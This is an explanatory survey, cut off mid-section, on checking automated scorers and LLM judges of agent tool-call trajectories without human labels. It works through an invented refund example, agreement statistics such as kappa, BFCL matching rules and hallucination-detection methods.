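# Validating automated metrics for LLM agent trajectories without human labels

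## What a trajectory contains and what it means to check a metric without labels

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by calling external tools, such as an order database or a payment service, and reading each result before choosing its next step. Companies use these agents in customer support, programming and office work. Developers want to know how often the agents get things right, but the agents' runs produce more records than people can read, so software does most of the scoring. Some of this software is fixed code, but much of it is a second language model, called the judge, which is given the record and prompted to assess whether the agent did well. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and the usual way to measure how many is to compare their scores with the verdicts of people who have read the same records. Often no such verdicts exist, so researchers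 have developed several ways to test a scorer without them.

A trajectory is the record of one agent run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took and what the environment returned. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a more compact form, with a goal, a series of steps and a final reply. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation. A tool call has a name and arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the function.

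### A refund as an example

Here is an invented case. A customer writes that the kettle from order 5512 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The shop's procedure requires the agent to identify the customer, find the order, confirm that the order qualifies for a refund, and only then pay. A correct run looks like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer(email="dana@example.com")` | customer C17 |
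| 2 | `lookup_order(order_id="5512")` | kettle, 40 dollars, bought by C17 |
| 3 | `check_eligibility(order_id="5512")` | eligible for 40 dollars |
| 4 | `issue_refund(order_id="5512", amount=40)` | refund recorded |

The agent then replies that it has refunded 40 dollars.

Suppose the agent skips step 3. The order happens to qualify, so the customer receives the same 40 dollars and the same reply, and only the list of calls shows that the agent paid without checking the order first. Mohammadi tested judges on this fault, among others, in a simulated support desk with nearly the same tools.

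There are four common ways to score the faulty run, and they do not agree about it.

A program can compare the run with a reference trajectory, a run that someone has accepted as correct. The run contains three of the four expected calls, so its score is 0.75 if the metric is the fraction of expected calls present. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed code of this kind to score agents on 3,808 synthetic tool-calling tasks.

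A program can also check only the outcome of a run and ignore the steps that led to it. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, compares the final database with a goal state and checks whether the agent communicated the required information (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, *Counsel*, 2026). The faulty refund passes because the database records the right refund. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of the scoring code in one such benchmark, treats these as two separate tests. It calls the database comparison language-neutral, but the other test searches the reply for set strings and is not, so an agent that wrote "forty dollars" would fail a search for "40".

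A judge can give the run a score. Verma and colleagues ask for 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects of the calls. Mohammadi asks for a yes-or-no flag and, if the judge sees the steps, the number of the step that went wrong. What the judge can catch depends on its view, the part of the trajectory that the developer shows it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) formally states that if a fault leaves the view unchanged, a judge whose verdict depends only on its input cannot tell the faulty run from the correct one. A judge that reads only the request and the reply gets identical text with and without step 3, so improving the model will not help.

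Finally, a judge can read two trajectories and pick the better one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) pairs a reference trajectory with a damaged copy, presents each pair in both orders, and asks the judge to answer "A", "B" or "tie". Whether the judge prefers the run with the eligibility check again depends on whether it can see the calls.

Such splits also occur outside invented examples. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation against policy. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it, but it failed the comparison of database states.

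### One name for two quantities

Some names for metrics refer both to the agent and to the judge, and published figures are easy to misread for that reason. "Tool-call accuracy" can mean the share of calls that the agent got right. In KC's work, however, "tool accuracy" is the rate at which a judge prefers the reference trajectory over the damaged one. The other metrics have the same double life:

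| Metric | As a figure about the agent | As a figure about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call accuracy | share of calls that the agent got right | share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trajectory with the right calls |
| Hallucination | how often the agent invents a tool, a value or a fact | how often the judge prefers the trajectory without the invented call |
| Length | how many steps the agent took | how often the judge prefers a trajectory padded with repeated steps |

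A score of 0.75 could mean that an agent made three of four expected calls, or that a judge picked the right trajectory in 30 of 40 comparisons. A developer has to change the agent to raise its score. The judge's score depends on its model, its prompt and how much of the trajectory it sees.

When a judge produces the agent's score, the judge's errors can distort that score. Suppose the agent passes a wrong argument in 20 of 100 runs, and the judge detects half of these errors and raises no false alarms. The developer will see 90 correct runs, when the true number is 80. The agent's score is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured the judge's accuracy.

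Verma and colleagues keep the levels separate by scoring the agent with code and then computing the judge's "alignment", which is one minus the gap between the judge's score and the code's. On the refund run without its eligibility check, the code gives the agent 0.75 for the share of expected tools it used. A judge that can only give 0, 0.5 or 1 will be off by at least 0.25, so its alignment can't exceed 0.75 even if it reads the trajectory perfectly.

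### Recall, false alarms, kappa, reliability and validity

In a hypothetical batch of 100 refund trajectories, 20 contain a fault and 80 are correct. A judge flags 16 of the faulty ones and 8 of the correct ones. Its recall, the share of faulty trajectories it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 0.80. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct trajectories it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 0.10.

Neither number is much use alone. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* points out that a judge that flags everything gets perfect recall. In August 2026, Mohammadi found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, nearly did this, flagging 99% of 300 faulty trajectories and all 100 correct ones.

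Raw agreement misleads in a different way. The judge in the invented batch gives the right verdict on 16 faulty and 72 correct trajectories, 88 in all. But a judge that passes every trajectory without reading it would be right 80 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

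Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates it by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products. The judge flags 24% of the trajectories and 20% are truly faulty, which gives 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048. It passes 76% and 80% are truly correct, which gives 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608. Chance agreement is therefore 0.656. Observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65.

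| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 16 faulty and 8 correct | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |

When one verdict dominates, chance agreement rises and kappa falls, even if the raters agree on nearly everything. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call this the kappa paradox and warn against comparing kappa values between studies, except in broad terms. The paradox matters for agents because their faults may be rare. If only 4 of 100 refunds were faulty, and a judge caught 2 of them and wrongly flagged 3 others, it would be right 95 times out of 100 but have a kappa of about 0.42.

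The same caution applies to a figure from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. They report that 85% raw agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. If there were only two possible verdicts and both were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Some of the difference between the two kappas may come from ties, since the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a draw.

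Reliability is whether a scorer gives the same verdict under the same conditions. If a developer runs the judge twice on the 100 trajectories and gets the same verdict on 97, its test-retest reliability is 0.97. Reliability is the easiest property to measure without labels because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. The judge that passes everything has a reliability of 1.00 and no validity. Im tested GPT-4.1 mini as the judge of 2,160 customer-service runs. Across two readings of the same run, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The 56.2% is not the judge's accuracy, because the benchmark's scoring can also be wrong. But since the judge rarely changed its verdict, random variation can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

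Validity is harder to express as a count. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proposes two conditions. The verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and it must change when an edit changes the correct verdict. Both are needed because a judge that never changes its verdict, which the paper compares to a thermometer welded to one reading, passes every test of the first condition. For the refund, one could take 20 correct trajectories and reword the replies without altering their meaning, then take the same 20 originals and delete the eligibility check. A judge that kept its verdict on 19 of the reworded runs and changed it on 6 of the runs without the check would score 0.95 and 0.30. The paper reports similar scores, 0.945 and 0.319, for seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. It tested single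 claims, not trajectories, so the numbers may not carry over to agents, though the reasoning does.

### Why labels are missing, and the oracle problem

To measure recall or false alarms, or to check the second of Chen and colleagues' conditions, someone must know which trajectories are faulty. Finding this out for ordinary agent logs takes a lot of time. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours for a person to annotate one trajectory from SWE-bench, a benchmark of such programming tasks, compared with about one hour for an experienced engineer to do the task itself.

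Checking the errors a judge has flagged is faster than annotating a trajectory from scratch, though by less than one might hope. Pisupati and colleagues hired three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, to decide whether the errors that judges had flagged were real. They needed about 20 minutes per trajectory for τ-bench and 30 for a data-science benchmark. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 trajectories would take 333 hours. Because these annotators looked only at what a judge had already flagged, their work would not reveal the errors that every judge missed.

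Access is another obstacle. Verma and colleagues say they generated their tasks because using real company records would require private tool definitions, an environment for rerunning the calls, and an independent way to certify that a trajectory is correct. Few people outside the company have all three.

Software testers call the underlying difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever decides if a program's behaviour is correct, and the problem is that one is hard to obtain. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978. It defines an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. Real oracles can lack soundness, which means accepting only correct behaviour, or completeness, which means accepting all correct behaviour.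 For a judge that flags failed trajectories, soundness means a recall of 1 and completeness means a false-alarm rate of 0.

Huo and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse because one request can have several acceptable answers and several acceptable paths to them. In the refund case, an agent could look up the order before the customer without causing harm. A test that rejects every departure from the reference would fail that agent, but a looser test may not detect the missing eligibility check.

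Testers have long made do with partial oracles. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate them with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester who doesn't know the answer for 1900 can still run the function twice and check that the results match, or run two independent versions and investigate any difference. Several checks on judges work the same way, except that the judge being tested is itself an oracle, so its own reliability is in doubt. Verma and colleagues declined to use another language model as their standard of correctness because the same doubt would apply to it.

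### What people still have to write

"Without human labels" means that nobody marks each trajectory right or wrong, though people still decide what counts as right. In the refund case, someone has to write the rule that the agent must check eligibility before paying, the four-call reference trajectory, or a list of faults to insert into correct runs so that the right verdict is known in advance.

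Checking a metric without labels takes less human work because people can write a few rules or references and reuse them across many trajectories. Mohammadi wrote one script for correct behaviour, eight rules, and six types of fault, and obtained exact labels for 400 trajectories "at no annotation cost". Im's simplest check needs only one fact per task, whether the agent should change the database, so 90 facts covered all 2,160 runs. KC wrote the reference tool tasks for *BabelJudge* by hand, and concedes that larger benchmarks would need more careful proof that their references are correct. An error in a reference does more damage than an error in one label because it affects every test case built on that reference.

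Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend a verdict. When a judge has the refund procedure in its prompt, its verdict can be checked against that procedure. If the prompt only asks whether the agent handled the case well, the judge relies on a standard it learned in training, which nobody can inspect. They reviewed 83 studies of LLM oracles for software, and in just over half, the oracles reached verdicts without any specification.

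Validation without human labels often still uses some human judgment. Verma and colleagues built their reference trajectories and scoring code without annotators, then asked people to assess 120 hard cases and found that the code matched them on 92.7% of the individual scores. Assessing such a sample takes much less work than labelling thousands of trajectories, but annotators can disagree with each other. Im's two annotators read the same policy document and agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in 74.2% of 120 runs, with a kappa of 0.306.

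## Scoring tool calls

A program that compares an agent's tool calls with a reference trajectory needs a rule for what counts as a match. The rule can compare only tool names or also their arguments, and it can require the same order, accept any order, or allow extra calls. Every such rule misses some faults and fails some correct runs.

If the program compares only tool names, an agent that calls `issue_refund` with an amount of 4,000 passes, even though the refund for order 5512 should be 40 dollars. Comparing the arguments would catch this mistake. But if `issue_refund` also took a written reason, the same comparison would fail an agent that wrote "kettle arrived broken" where the reference has "item damaged on arrival".

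### Order and extra calls

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four ways to compare trajectories in its agentevals package:

- Strict mode requires the same calls in the same order, though the wording of the messages may differ.
- Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order.
- Superset mode requires every call in the reference and allows others.
- Subset mode allows only calls that appear in the reference, and doesn't require all of them.

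By default, two calls are equal only if they use the same tool with the same arguments, but developers can change this rule. The table applies the four modes to variants of the refund run, all with correct arguments.

| Run | Strict | Unordered | Superset | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the four expected calls in order | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Looks up the order before the customer | fail | pass | pass | pass |
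| Pays before checking eligibility | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Skips the eligibility check | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Sends an extra email at the end | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Looking up the order before the customer is harmless, because neither lookup needs the other's result. Paying before checking eligibility makes the check pointless. Strict mode fails both runs and the other three modes pass both, so no mode scores both correctly. LangChain recommends strict mode when one step must come before another, such as a policy lookup before an authorization. A shop that followed this advice would catch the early payment but also fail every run that looked up the order before the customer.

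### Comparing arguments

The best-known program for comparing arguments is part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. It converts each call into a syntax tree, which holds the tool's name and its arguments' names and values, and compares this tree with the expected one. The conversion removes differences in spacing. The program never runs the calls, and Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the method scales easily to thousands of functions.

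The tool's name and the names, types and values of the arguments must match exactly. If a task expects several calls, one wrong call fails the whole task, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025). Items in a list must be in the expected order. But when an agent issues several calls at once, their order doesn't matter under the version 4 rules, as *UniACE* (2026) restates them in a prompt for a judge.

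The March 2026 release of BFCL's package lists four versions of the benchmark. The syntax-tree comparison dates from version 1 and covers single-turn tasks. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations, which BFCL scores by running the calls in a simulated environment and comparing the resulting state with the expected one. Version 4 added web search and memory. According to *bfcl guide*, an undated personal guide, multi-turn conversations make up 30% of the version 4 total, and search and memory make up 40%. If these weights are right, most of a model's overall BFCL score no longer comes from comparing syntax trees.

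The comparison rejects some valid calls. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, studied the rejections and found five recurring causes:

- The agent lists items in a different order from the reference, although the order has no meaning.
- The agent leaves out an argument whose default value is the expected one.
- A text value differs only in capitals, spacing, punctuation or date format.
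- An argument contains a nested object, which the BFCL program can't compare.
- The reference contains a list of lists, which can mean either several acceptable values or a single nested value.

They wrote a corrected program and used both programs to score the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. On BFCL's own 2,351 single-turn tasks, the model's measured accuracy rose from 84.13% to 86.73%. It rose far more on other datasets, from 17.35% to 82.32% on 60,000 tasks from xLAM and from 0% to 53.16% on 506 tasks from *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of tool use in conversations. A developer who uses BFCL's program for a new set of tools should therefore first run it on some calls known to be correct.

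Agarwal and colleagues also had to correct 27% of the entries in the conversation benchmark, so a low score can result from errors in the reference as well as from how the tool call is compared with it.

Their program accepts a multi-word text if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the expected text. *CONFETTI* also scores text arguments by similarity and requires exact matches for everything else. This solves the problem of the kettle that "arrived broken". But two texts can be similar overall and still differ in the one word that matters, such as a street name in a delivery address.

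### Four partial scores

A pass-or-fail comparison gives no credit for calls that are almost right. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma et al.) instead uses four scores between 0 and 1 to show which aspect of the calls went wrong.

| Score | Formula | What doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (unexpected tools + missing tools) / expected tools, with a minimum of 0 | order, repeated calls, arguments |
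| Sequence | positions with the expected tool / expected calls | arguments, extra calls at the end |
| Query coverage | expected tools used / expected tools | order, extra calls, repeated calls, arguments |
| Parameter structure | average over the calls made: 1 if the argument names are exactly those expected, 0.5 if there are also extra names, 0 if a name is missing or the tool is not in the reference | argument values, calls the agent never made |

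Suppose the agent handling the refund makes these calls:

| Position | Expected | Made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` | `lookup_order` |
| 2 | `lookup_order` | `get_customer` |
| 3 | `check_eligibility` | `issue_refund` |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | `send_email` |

The agent called one unexpected tool and left out one expected tool, so tool selection is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. No position has the expected tool, so sequence is 0. The agent used three of the four expected tools, so coverage is 0.75. If those three calls have the right argument names, each scores 1 for parameter structure. The email call scores 0 because its tool is not in the reference, so the average over the four calls is 0.75.

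The agent's serious fault in this run was paying without checking eligibility, but you can't tell this from any of the four scores. An agent that checked eligibility but skipped the order lookup, calling `check_eligibility`, `get_customer`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, would also score 0.5, 0, 0.75 and 0.75, though its omission may do no harm. Giving more weight to the scores that matter most to the developer, as Verma and colleagues suggest, can't distinguish the two runs, because identical scores give the same total under any weights.

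Other faults leave the scores unchanged or lower them no more than a harmless difference would:

| Run | Tool selection | Sequence | Coverage | Parameter structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order before the customer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays before checking eligibility | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the expected calls, then pays again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays 4,000 dollars instead of 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

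The double payment gets perfect scores because tool selection and coverage count each tool once, and the sequence metric stops at the last expected position. The 4,000-dollar payment also gets perfect scores because the parameter structure metric compares only argument names. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) scores argument names and values separately, and the value score would detect the wrong amount.

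The four scores overlap, although Verma and colleagues call them "orthogonal" and give them equal weight when they need a single number. If the agent makes every expected call except the eligibility check, tool selection and coverage both fall to 0.75 and sequence falls to 0.5, so the average counts a single omission three times.

In one example, the paper reports a coverage of 0.67 for a run that called all the expected tools and one extra, but the formula gives 1. Anyone who reuses the formulas should therefore check them against the published code.

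### Valid alternative paths

Verma and colleagues give an example of a valid run that loses points. A customer asks whether a purchase of 184.73 dollars is unusual for them. The reference first calculates how unusual the time was, then how unusual the amount was, and then combines the two results. Llama 3.3 70B did the first two steps in the opposite order. It got full marks on three scores but 0.33 on sequence, because only the last of its three calls was in the expected position.

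Agents can also lose points by choosing an equivalent tool. One of the toolsets in *AgentJudgeBench* includes both `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`. A human reviewer considered them interchangeable, but the program counts a swap as one missing tool and one unexpected tool.

BFCL has similar problems. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed version 4's verdicts on 200 runs by MiniMax-M2.7 and disagreed with 40 of them. The paper doesn't report how many of these disagreements involved a valid alternative path. It lists other causes, such as differences in punctuation and comparisons of whole records when only a few fields mattered.

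*Forethought* (2026) also reports a review of BFCL version 4 results. Both papers mention three experts and about 89 hours of work, so they may describe the same review. *Forethought* doesn't claim the experts were independent of the system it was testing, and it says nobody has audited their corrections. The 40 disagreements are therefore weaker evidence than a fully independent audit would provide.

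*Forethought* offers a rule for deciding which departures from the reference to accept. Its reviewers accepted a run that BFCL had failed if it reached the same state by another valid path, differed only in formatting, or included preparation that the reference had left out. They rejected a run if the agent had taken an unrequested action with real side effects. Under this rule, an agent can look up the order before looking up the customer but can't send an unrequested email.

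A program can apply part of this rule if someone writes down which calls depend on which. Such a list is called a dependency graph. The refund needs three entries:

- `lookup_order` comes before `check_eligibility`.
- `check_eligibility` comes before `issue_refund`.
- `get_customer` comes before `issue_refund`.

Four calls can occur in 24 sequences, three of which satisfy the graph. The program would accept an agent that looked up the order first and reject one that paid before checking. It could also report which condition the agent broke, so the missing eligibility check would no longer look the same as a missing lookup. Verma and colleagues built each task around a dependency graph with one of six shapes, but their sequence formula doesn't use the graph.

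The graph has to be right. If it omits the rule that the check comes before the payment, the program will accept the early payment, and an unnecessary condition will make the program reject valid runs again.

A dependency graph also doesn't show when two tools do the same job. To allow for interchangeable tools, a developer can write several accepted trajectories, compare the run with each, and keep the best score. This works well when there are two or three distinct ways to do a task, but badly when steps can be reordered, because five independent lookups can occur in 120 orders. A developer can combine the two methods by writing one graph for each distinct way of doing the task. Even then, the program will fail an agent that finds a valid path nobody thought of.

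Another way to allow for alternative paths is to check the results of the calls. Vaghasiya and colleagues' benchmark, Tool-Veritas, gives each task a list of conditions, such as "the calendar contains this event", that a program checks after every turn. A judge assesses only what code can't check reliably, such as the quality of the agent's messages, and it can't overrule a failed condition. Across 420 runs by six models, the benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts 95.5% of the time. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark had failed a run that the experts accepted. The tasks differed from BFCL's, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the method is better. For the refund, a condition that the customer has received exactly 40 dollars would catch the double payment. The missing eligibility check would go unnoticed unless the shop's system recorded such checks and a condition required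 that record.

### How often a person agreed with the program

Verma and colleagues had people check their scoring code on 20 hard tasks for each shape of dependency graph, with one annotator per task. The annotator saw the request, the available tools, the agent's calls, the expected calls and the code's scores, and then agreed or disagreed with each score.

| Score | Tasks on which the annotator agreed | Agreement |
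|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 111 of 120 | 92.5% |
| Parameter structure | 99 of 120 | 82.5% |
| Sequence | 117 of 120 | 97.5% |
| Query coverage | 118 of 120 | 98.3% |
| All four | 445 of 480 | 92.7% |

In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameter structure, the agent had supplied an extra argument that the tool's description allowed but the reference didn't contain. The program gives such a call 0.5, but the annotators considered it correct. For example, an agent would lose half a point for adding an optional reason to its refund call. In the other five cases, the annotators thought the program had been too lenient. The disagreements over tool selection involved equivalent tools and reasonable extra calls.

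Extra arguments have little effect on the benchmark's averages. Verma and colleagues found that only 0.83% of 186,654 calls had extra arguments and no other fault in the argument names. Accepting those extra arguments would raise the average parameter score from 90.5% to 91.0%. The effect could be larger for a company whose tools have many optional arguments.

The overall figure of 92.7% probably overstates the program's accuracy. People who see a score before judging it tend to be influenced by it. Each task had only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed, and Im's two annotators often disagreed. The annotators were also given no score for argument values, so if the program missed a refund of the wrong amount, that would not have lowered the figure. On the other hand, the sample deliberately included many runs with imperfect scores, which are more open to dispute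 than perfect ones.

The 97.5% agreement on sequence is surprising, since the formula penalizes harmless changes in order. Such changes may have been rare in the sample, or the annotators may have checked whether the program applied its formula correctly rather than whether the order mattered.

### Scoring without a reference trajectory

When nobody has written a reference, a judge can assess the calls against the user's request, the tool descriptions and the agent's instructions. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent’s GPA?*, divide this work among several judges, each with its own prompt. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action, and the framework has five metrics:

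- Goal Fulfillment asks if the final outcome meets the user's goal.
- Logical Consistency asks if each step follows from earlier steps and respects the agent's instructions.
- Execution Efficiency looks for redundant or unnecessary steps.
- Plan Quality asks if the agent's plan is a good way to reach the goal.
- Plan Adherence asks if the agent did what it had planned.

Two further judges score tool use. Tool Selection checks whether the agent chose the most suitable tool for each part of the task. Tool Calling checks whether the arguments make sense, whether the conditions for using the tool were met, and whether the agent interpreted the result correctly.

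In the refund run with the missing check and the extra email, Goal Fulfillment should be high because the customer got the money back. The missing check falls under Tool Calling, provided the judge is given the rule that a refund requires one. The email falls under Execution Efficiency. No metric gives a reason to penalize the agent for looking up the order first. These judges could make the distinctions that the four formulas miss, but only if the underlying model reads the trajectory carefully.

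Jia and colleagues tested the judges in October 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. They took 117 trajectories of a web research agent from TRAIL, a dataset in which experts had marked the agent's errors, and set aside 59 for the final test. These 59 contained 281 marked errors. Together, the judges found 267 (95%) and correctly located 241. TRAIL's own single judge found 154 and located 138. The GPA judges' scores were also fairly stable across five runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.77.

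The 95% figure is recall, and several judges have more chances to find an error than one does. The published precision and recall for the Tool Selection judge imply that it caught 101 of the 104 errors that annotators had assigned to it, plus 55 that they had assigned only to other judges. Those figures cover only the 281 marked errors and exclude any correct steps that the judge flagged, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

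The researchers also used human labels when building the judges. They refined the prompts repeatedly and included one or two labelled examples. Three annotators then read each judge's output and decided whether it had identified the marked error, and they could have been too generous. A company that used the same prompts on a different kind of agent, without any labelled examples, might get worse results.

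## Scoring hallucination

Comparing an agent's calls with a reference shows whether the calls were right, but not where the agent got its information. An agent can guess an order number correctly, or make four perfect calls and then tell the customer something untrue. Researchers call both hallucination. A simple program can catch some kinds of hallucination, while others need a judge. The table shows five kinds in invented versions of the refund run, with the simplest check that can catch each.

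| What the agent invents | Example | Cheapest adequate check |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | It calls `reverse_charge`, which the shop doesn't have. | Look up the name in the list of tools. |
| An argument value | It pays 45 dollars, a figure that appears in no message or result. | Search the request and earlier results for the value. |
| A thought that contradicts the evidence | Its reasoning mentions a toaster, though the lookup returned a kettle. | Ask a judge to compare the thought with earlier results. |
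| A claim in the reply | It promises that the money will arrive in two days. | Search for names and numbers with code, and give the rest to a judge. |
| Success | It reports a refund after `issue_refund` returned an error. | Compare the claim with the payment result or the database. |

A published hallucination figure may cover only one row of this table. KC's hallucination detection rate, for example, concerns invented tool calls.

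### Tools and arguments

Every agent receives a list of its tools, so a program can detect a call to an undefined tool by checking the name against that list. Strong models rarely make this mistake. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) tested nine models on GTA, a benchmark of tool tasks that often involve images. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a nonexistent tool in about 0.3% of its steps, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 24%.

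Agent software often automatically rejects tool calls that fail format checks. Qiu, Liu and colleagues argue in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) that hallucinations are riskier when they pass these checks and the run continues. A call can have a valid name and still rest on a false assumption about the environment. According to *StateMirror* (2026), 1,931 of 4,398 coding-agent trajectories contained at least one hallucinated tool call. Such calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, so checking only the outcome would miss many of them.

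A program can catch invented argument values by keeping a pool of the values the agent has seen. The pool starts with the names, numbers and identifiers in the request and the agent's instructions, and the program adds the values from each tool result. After the first two steps of the refund run, the pool includes 5512, C17 and 40. If the agent then pays 45 dollars, the program flags the call because 45 is not in the pool.

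This method can flag correct values and miss wrong ones. If an agent correctly refunds $65 for two items costing $40 and $25, the method flags the total because the agent calculated it and never saw it. The method also passes a mistaken payment of $5,512 if 5512 is in the pool as an order number. Storing each value with its field name would catch the overpayment.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a stricter method for test data. A language model plays the user and reveals its request gradually. A hidden list tracks which arguments of the correct calls the user has given enough information to fill in. If the agent fills in an argument too early, the program labels that argument ungrounded. An agent that called `lookup_order` with 5512 before the customer had given the number would fail, even though the number was right. The method needs a simulated user and the correct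 calls, so a developer can't apply it directly to ordinary logs.

### TRACE and its evidence bank

An agent's thoughts are prose, and searching for matching values can't show whether a sentence follows from the evidence. Kim and colleagues use a judge for this in their framework, TRACE, but they organize what it reads. The procedure has four steps:

1. The program creates an empty evidence bank.
2. The judge reads the agent's next thought, the user's request, the list of input files and the bank so far, and decides whether the thought is grounded.
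3. The program adds the tool that the agent called, its arguments and its result to the bank.
4. After the last step, the program divides the number of ungrounded thoughts by the number of steps.

H(t) is 1 when the thought at step t is not grounded in E₍ₜ₋₁₎, the bank before step t, and 0 otherwise. The trajectory's score is the average of H(t). The judge doesn't use the result of step t because the agent wrote the thought before it made the call.

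Here is how the definition applies to a refund run without the eligibility check:

| Step | Thought | Evidence bank before the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll find the customer first." | empty | grounded |
| 2 | "The customer is C17. Next, the order." | customer C17 | grounded |
| 3 | "The order qualifies, so I'll pay." | customer C17; kettle, 40 dollars, bought by C17 | hallucinated |
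| 4 | "The refund is recorded, so I can reply." | the above; refund recorded | grounded |

The score is 1/4, or 0.25. The judge's prompt allows plans and reasonable inferences, but defines a hallucination as a specific, verifiable fact that is missing from the evidence or contradicts it. The thought at step 3 is therefore a hallucination even if the order qualifies.

The same rule applies when an agent correctly uses its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues chose this definition because they want to know whether an agent can select and use the right tool, and an agent that answers from memory hasn't shown that. The rule suits claims about refunds, since shop policies change and a remembered policy may be out of date. It makes less sense for stable facts, such as a kettle being a kitchen appliance, and the judge has to decide what counts as a reasonable inference.

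TRACE can also miss the skipped check. If the agent had written only "Now I'll issue the refund" at step 3, the judge would probably accept the thought as a plan.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues started with GTA's human-written reference trajectories. They had GPT-4o reorder steps where the order didn't matter, insert faults and label them. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each trajectory, and the researchers kept only those all three accepted. One person reviewed 100 random outputs from each checking model and agreed with 98.79%. The final set has 761 trajectories, and 251 of them contain an inserted hallucination.

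The researchers compared TRACE with a plain judge that read each trajectory without an evidence bank. The table gives the share of steps on which each judge matched the hallucination label.

| Judge model | Plain judge | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| o3-mini | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 93.8% |

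The evidence bank raised accuracy by four to seven percentage points for three models and made little difference for the other two. The accuracies are less impressive than they look because most steps in the test set probably contain no hallucination. If the 761 trajectories average four steps, and the 251 with hallucinations have one hallucinated thought each, a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 92% of the time. The published table gives neither recall nor a false-alarm rate.

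The inserted faults were also fairly blatant. GPT-4o was prompted to misread or fabricate part of a tool's output, for instance by naming a different brand of beer. The test set therefore provides little evidence about whether judges can apply the rule on internal knowledge.

The judges disagreed widely on real agent runs. Claude Sonnet 4 gave Llama 3.1 8B's runs an average hallucination rate of 32%, while Llama 3.3 70B gave the same runs 5%. Both judges had scored above 95% on the test set, so a judge that is accurate on inserted faults may still mismeasure an agent's real hallucination rate.

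### Hallucinated actions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) judges the agent's next action together with the reasoning behind it. It defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent currently observes. Actions that are wrong because the agent doesn't know the software, plans badly or has lost earlier steps from its context window don't count as hallucinations. *MIRAGE-Bench* treats every hallucinated action as wrong, whereas under TRACE an agent can hallucinate and still be right.

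The benchmark covers six situations in which agents tend to hallucinate. The shop examples here are invented:

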